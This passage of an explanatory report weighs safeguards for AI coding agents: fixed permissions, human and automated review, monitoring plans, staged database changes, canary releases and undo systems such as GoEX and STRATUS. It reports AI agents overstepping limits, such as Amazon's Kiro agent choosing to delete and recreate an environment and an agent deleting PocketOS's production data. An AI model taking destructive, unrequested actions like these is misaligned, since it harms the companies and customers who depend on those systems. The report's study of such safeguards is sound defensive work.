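Anthropic's study hardly tested any of this, because its testers had no stake in the project and saw only the text of a command. It is strong evidence against relying on quick approvals of individual commands, but much weaker evidence about how well an owner would check an action given ten minutes and a list of the affected systems.

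#### Amazon's outages

Amazon added human review after several outages, though it disputes that AI caused them. In December 2025, customers in one region lost access to AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending. The Financial Times, in a report that SoylentNews reposted, wrote that the interruption lasted 13 hours, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

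Amazon blamed user error instead, specifically a misconfigured role, meaning that someone had set the access permissions wrongly. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Both accounts may be right, since an agent can choose a destructive action and a bad permission can let it through. Amazon's new safeguards included mandatory peer review for access to production. (A much larger AWS outage two months earlier had a different cause. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon attributed that one to a bug in its automation software.)

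In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before a staff meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

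If Amazon's account is correct, a gate on agents' actions would not have prevented that incident, because a person made the change. A second engineer might have prevented it, but only by checking the advice against a more reliable source than the same wiki.

Reports of what Amazon did next also conflict. According to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which changes to 335 critical systems need two reviews and written documentation. Amazon has not published outage rates from before and after any extra review began, so outsiders can't tell whether it reduced outages.

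Opinions on human review seem to differ even within Amazon. Hembree (2026) reports in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that the company's top security engineer considers the approve-or-reject model broken because people are too inconsistent.

#### Older evidence on sign-off

Survey evidence from before coding agents weighs against requiring approval from people outside the team. DORA, a research group that studies how organisations release software, reported in 2019 that companies were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers in delivering software if a senior manager or an outside board had to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that formal outside approval went with fewer failed changes. It recommended review by colleagues during development, backed by automated tests.

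This was a correlation, and companies may well add approvals because their changes keep failing. It is also evidence against Amazon's reported rule only if the senior engineers don't know the systems involved, because review by a senior colleague from the same team is closer to the peer review that DORA favoured. DORA's 2025 report found that greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable releases, which makes good review more valuable but doesn't show who should do it.

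A newer proposal uses past approvals to decide when people can stop reviewing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an article that suggests letting agents perform a type of action without review once people approve about 95% of those requests unchanged. Irreversible actions and those that could cause widespread damage would always need approval. The 95% figure is one writer's suggestion rather than a measured threshold. Anthropic's figures show that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so an agent could pass this test because people were approving requests without reading them. The permanent approval requirement for high-risk actions is the better part of the proposal.

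### What fixed permissions guarantee

Fixed permissions aren't subject to fatigue, and no argument from an agent can change them. They also work when the dependency map is wrong. If an agent's token cannot delete production volumes, the agent can't delete one by misidentifying it.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A credential limited to staging | The agent can't use it to change production | Harm within staging, or to anything that secretly relies on it |
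| A 48-hour delay before deletion becomes final | Someone has 48 hours to recover the data | Overwritten data, and failures while the data is unavailable |
| A backup that the agent's credentials can't reach | The agent can't destroy the copy | Loss of everything newer than the backup |

Any one of these safeguards would have made the PocketOS deletion far less serious, but each works only if someone has set it up correctly. Crane did not know how much his token allowed, and Amazon says a misconfigured role was the sole cause of the Cost Explorer interruption. A team can easily test the setup by trying a forbidden action with the agent's own credentials on a disposable volume.

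Permissions can't assess the actions they allow, which is their main weakness. An agent that maintains the customer table needs permission to change its columns, so the database will accept the rename even if a partner company depends on the column. A deletion delay doesn't apply, because the agent has deleted nothing. The backup would survive but wouldn't prevent the export from failing. Forbidding all renames would protect the partner but would also block harmless ones.

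Permissions that change with each task are more precise. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAUTH, which turns the user's request into a list of the operations it implies and blocks everything else. PAUTH could authorise 71 of 100 test tasks from the user's original wording. The other 29 left some detail open, so it asked the user. When PAUTH mistranslates a request, it nearly always blocks a legitimate operation rather than allowing an extra one.

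That would stop an agent from deleting a volume during an unrelated task, but not from renaming the column, which the user asked for.

Strict permissions may also protect less than somewhat looser ones if users remove them. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that users who keep running into mistaken refusals may turn a guardrail off or grant broader access. People already do this with approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

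### Dividing the work

The three checks work well on different actions. No single test covers all the cases below, so the entries are estimates based on the evidence for each method.

| Action | Fixed permissions | Automated reviewer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a production volume during a staging task | Prevent it if the credential covers only staging | Would probably block it as destructive and unrequested | Might approve it after dozens of harmless prompts |
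| Deleting "the old branch" when three fit | Allow it | Often lets a wrong guess through | Knows which branch they meant |
| Renaming the customer column | Allow it | Would probably allow it, since the user asked for it | Can stop it if the request mentions the export |

It makes sense to use permissions first, since they prevent the worst outcomes without anyone having to review each action. An automated reviewer can then check what remains. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, it would wrongly block about 40 of every 10,000 harmless actions, few enough for a person to examine properly if the agent can't find another way. It would wrongly block far more on ambiguous tasks, but those are also the tasks where asking the user helps most.

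People can then spend their time on a short list of actions that always need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes this approach in a system for running scientific workflows. The system's agents edit the user's project files freely but need approval to submit a workflow, even when the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Only the fully autonomous setting removes this requirement.

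Such a list treats all column renames the same, as fixed tiers do. The oversight layer could add a rule, based on the dependency map, to hold any change with a downstream system that another company relies on.

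## What should be watched after the action, and what can be undone?

After an agent acts, someone should watch every system on the dependency map until each has done its normal work at least once. How much they can undo depends on what has happened since the action. For example, no command can recall an invoice that a customer has already read.

### From the map to a monitoring plan

The map already lists the downstream systems and their owners. To turn it into a monitoring plan, the agent gives each system a signal, a normal range, a time limit, a stopping condition and a responsible person. Suppose the agent renames the column at 14:00 on a Tuesday. The export program runs every night, but the partner company collects the files only on Mondays. With invented numbers, the plan might look like this:

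| System | Signal | Normal range | Check by | Stop if | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Share of requests that fail | Under 0.5% | Tuesday 15:00 | Above 2% for five minutes | Finance's engineer on duty |
| Invoice mailer | Invoices sent | 380–450 a night | Tuesday 23:00 | Fewer than 300, or any without a customer address | Finance's engineer on duty |
| Nightly report | Rows in the finished report | Within 5% of last Wednesday | Wednesday 03:00 | No report, or an empty address column | Analytics lead |
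| Partner company's export | The partner's confirmation of its import | Every row accepted | Monday 12:00 | No confirmation, or any row rejected | Analytics lead, who calls the partner |

Watching for one hour would cover only billing. If billing still works at 15:00, billing and the invoice mailer drop out of the earlier expected-loss estimate, which falls from $16,100 to $10,500. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering, recommends that a trial last at least as long as the system takes to process one unit of work. For the export, that means watching for at least a week.

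A successful report on Wednesday morning wouldn't show that the export worked, either. The report could finish with an empty address column, which the export would copy. The estimate leaves out this case because it counts the export as failing only when the report fails.

Three of the four signals count finished work instead of errors, because a job that never starts may not log an error. If the normal range for a signal is too narrow, harmless variation sets off alarms and people start to ignore them, while real failures go unnoticed if the range is too wide. Google recommends choosing a few signals that reflect problems users would notice, such as failed or slow requests, and warns against comparing a business day with a weekend. The plan therefore compares the report with last Wednesday's.

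The agent's session will probably end within minutes of the rename, so the oversight layer has to schedule the later checks. The team should agree beforehand what happens when a stopping condition is met, so that the engineer on duty doesn't have to decide on the spot. An agent shouldn't send test requests to live systems to save time. Google notes that artificial traffic on a billing system could charge real customers.

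### Changing the column in stages

Because programs may still use the old name, GitLab, which makes software for developers, tells its own engineers that the standard way of renaming a column requires downtime. The staged version, which earlier sections recommended for the customer table, takes six steps:

1. Add an empty column called `contact_email` and leave `email` alone. No program reads the new column yet.
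2. Keep the columns in step, so that a change to either one also reaches the other.
3. Copy the existing addresses into the new column in small batches, then check that the columns match.
4. Move the programs that read the table to the new column one at a time. Watch each one, and everything downstream of it, for a full cycle before moving the next.
5. Check the access log until nothing has read `email` for at least as long as the slowest job takes to come round.
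6. Remove `email`.

Microsoft (2026) uses a similar order in a guide to splitting a name column into first and last names. Its example starts writing to both the old and new columns before it copies the old rows, so rows that arrive during the copying are already complete. Agile Data, a website on database methods, uses a trigger for step 2. A trigger is a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes, so it also covers programs that nobody found, such as an old script that still writes to `email`. Agile Data's example records the planned removal date in a comment on the old column.

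For step 5, the team could follow *Canary Release*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, which suggests tracking which versions clients still use and dropping the old one once its use falls to a certain level. For the customer table, that level should be zero, since the last remaining client could be the one that matters most. Before step 6, the team could withdraw permission to read `email` for a week. Any program that still needs the column would fail, but restoring the permission takes seconds.

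Making a change in stages helps even when one company controls all the software, because its servers seldom switch over at the same moment. Suppose a change adds an index, a lookup list that helps a database find rows. A server that has switched adds a row and its index entry. Another server that hasn't switched then deletes the row but leaves the entry, which now points at nothing. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1* (Rae and Sodhi, 2013) showed that many common changes to a database's structure can corrupt data in this way. Its protocol replaces each such change with a sequence of safe ones.

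### Gradual release and rare faults

Once a shared column exists under both its old and new names, a company can let 5% of billing's requests read the new one and compare them with the rest, which engineers call a canary release. Renaming the column directly would change it for every customer at once. In Google's example, a new version that fails 20% of its requests receives 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. An alarm on the whole service might miss that 1%, so engineers have to monitor the two groups separately.

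A small share of traffic limits the damage but also makes rare faults harder to find. If a fault affects each request with probability p, the chance that n requests all avoid it is:

```
P(no failure appears) = (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose billing handles 20,000 requests a day, spread evenly, and the new version fails on 1 in 1,000 of them. The 5% share is 1,000 requests a day.

| Length of trial | Requests in the trial | Chance that no failure appears |
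|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 42 | 96% |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 37% |
| 3 days | 3,000 | 5% |

After a one-day trial, the team would have a 37% chance of releasing a version that fails about 20 requests a day. Even three days may not be enough if some requests fail without the fault. If 0.5% of requests usually fail, the team would expect 15 failures in 3,000 requests without the fault and 18 with it. Chance alone often changes the count by four, so the engineers would have to look at the error messages as well as the total.

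The formula also assumes that the fault occurs at random. If the fault affects only one customer, and the company assigns customers to the trial at random, there is a 95% chance that this customer is not in the trial, however long it lasts. A team that knows which customer could lose the most can test that customer's case separately.

Shared systems can hide a fault too. If the new version of billing slows the customer table, both groups slow down and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore recommends checking against fixed targets as well. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, which leaves the rest to other safeguards. One of the company's engineers co-wrote the article.

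### What it means to undo an action

People use "undo" for three different things, which leave different problems behind.

| Method | Example with the customer table | What it leaves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved state | Load Monday night's backup | Every customer added since Monday is missing |
| Reverse the operation | Rename `contact_email` back to `email` | The reports and invoices that already failed |
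| Compensate for the effect | Email a correction to customers who received a wrong invoice | They have already read, and perhaps paid, the first one |

Research on automated planning defines an action as reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the initial state, as *POLAR* (2026) explains. Sending an email is not reversible by this definition. In the 1980s, database researchers handled such cases with what they called a saga, which splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment.

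*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context, its record of its own work, back to an earlier point, but can only partly roll back the outside world. Rolling back one without the other is dangerous. For example, if the context is cut back to just before the agent sent an email, the agent has no record of the email and may send it again.

An agent can also repeat an action because the confirmation got lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks such as renewing a subscription. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the service carried out the request but the confirmation never arrived, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. When software simply sent failed requests again, 53.3% of runs produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. Commercial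 models also showed a gap between completing tasks and recovering from faults.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In the three of 12 test tasks where the service recognised these keys, they eliminated duplicates. In five tasks where nothing blocked duplicates, every run produced one, with or without a key. An agent should therefore check what happened before it retries an action or undoes one, since an undo such as a refund could also be issued twice.

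### When a rollback does harm

A rollback also changes a live system, so it has a blast radius, which may have grown since the original action. Suppose Finance notices the rename on Wednesday and updates billing to read `contact_email`. The following Monday, the partner company complains and an agent restores the old name, which fixes the export but stops billing.

Restoring Tuesday's backup would be worse, because it would erase the customers who joined since then but leave the invoices in their inboxes. PocketOS had this problem when Stripe kept billing customers who were missing from the restored database.

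Other agents make such conflicts more likely because they adapt quickly. If a billing agent responded to the rename by creating an empty `email` column, the reverse rename would fail because the name would already be taken. An agent that deleted the new column to free the name would destroy any addresses customers had entered in the meantime.

Before a rollback, the agent should therefore search the dependency graph again for anything that has changed since the action. Often it's safer to add a fix than to roll back. On Monday, the team could add an `email` column that copies `contact_email`, which would repair the export without affecting billing.

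### GoEX: act first, then let the user decide

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses undo as the main safeguard. The software runs an action, then lets the user keep or undo the result. Patil, Zhang and colleagues argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action in advance.

GoEX can undo an action in two ways. The first is to have a language model write a command to reverse it. For databases and files, GoEX can first try the action and the reversal in an isolated container, using a miniature database that the model also writes or a copy of the folder. The second is to preserve the earlier state, by holding a database change in an open transaction until the user decides whether to keep it, or by storing earlier versions of files in Git.

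Patil and colleagues say that a model-written reversal for a web service comes with "no guarantees", and that their approach is to let the model be wrong at most once. GoEX records whether each reversal worked and uses that record next time. This approach is reasonable for a chat message, but a company could lose its production database if a single reversal fails. Developers who need more certainty can restrict the agent to commands they have already confirmed are reversible.

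Neither method would protect the systems downstream of the column rename. The reversal would pass its test, because the miniature database doesn't include the nightly report. An open transaction would protect the column, but in PostgreSQL it would also lock the table, so billing would have to wait for the user.

When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting the agent's credentials. If the user asks for a Slack message, the software finds the word "Slack" in the request and provides only the Slack login. The agent can't reach the user's bank, but it can still send the wrong message to the wrong person. Patil and colleagues cite deleting a Slack message as an example of undoing an action, but someone may already have read it. They report no tests of how often the reversals work.

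### STRATUS: undo any repair that makes things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, a peer-reviewed paper, used undo to let agents repair failing cloud services without a person. Separate agents detect the failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo bad repairs. Only the repair and undo agents can change anything, and they never run at the same time. Each attempt follows the same steps:

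1. Record the current state of the system and its severity score.
2. Run the repair, using at most 20 commands.
3. Measure the severity again. If it is no higher than before, keep the repair. Otherwise, undo the commands in reverse order.

```
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service targets + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

The weights w1 to w3 are adjustable, and a complete outage counts as infinite severity. To keep undo possible, STRATUS either rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

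If every undo works perfectly, the severity after an attempt is never higher than before it, but it can rise during the attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues call these peaks hidden because other agents don't see them, but customers would notice them.

The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab:

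| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full STRATUS, with undo and retry | 9 (69.2%) |
| Retry without undo | 3 (23.1%) |
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) |

The best rival agent solved six of the 13 problems. On the ITBench benchmark, STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems and its rival solved 9.2%. With only 13 problems in the first test, the 95% confidence interval for STRATUS's 69.2% success rate runs from about 42% to 87%. Still, the drop from nine solved problems to three suggests that retrying helps mainly when the agent can undo its failed attempts. The full version took about 14 minutes per problem, compared with four for the best rival.

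These scores measure successful repairs, not harm avoided. According to *Incident-Arena* (2026), a repair passes on AIOpsLab if every service is running afterwards, and on ITBench if the alert clears. On eight ITBench problems, STRATUS succeeded by restarting the failed parts, because the planted faults didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not work on real faults.

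The STRATUS paper also notes that its guarantee assumes no one else is changing the system, and that STRATUS can't perfectly undo every change to an application's own data or to outside systems. The severity score counts only what the monitoring detects by the end of the attempt, so STRATUS would probably keep the column rename, because the report didn't fail until hours later.

### Holding effects back

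Some later work tries to delay irreversible effects. *Cordon* (Dong, 2026) describes software that stages an agent's outside effects, checks the whole task, and only then releases them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) also checks the work before its effects spread, and rolls back or compensates for them if the check fails.

Researchers disagree about who should write the compensating steps. SagaLLM, a 2025 system, prepares them while it plans a job. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose each compensating step and its inputs, so a model error could spoil the recovery as well as the original action. *POLAR* criticises both SagaLLM and STRATUS because a reviewer can't inspect the recovery path until after the action has run.

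Few of these ideas have reached everyday use. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, found just one study of agent applications in production.

The company doesn't need a new system to hold back the partner's file, though, because the export writes it on Wednesday morning and the partner doesn't collect it until Monday. If someone in analytics opens the file on Wednesday and finds the address column empty, they have five days to replace it. Once the partner has imported the file, the company can only send a correction.
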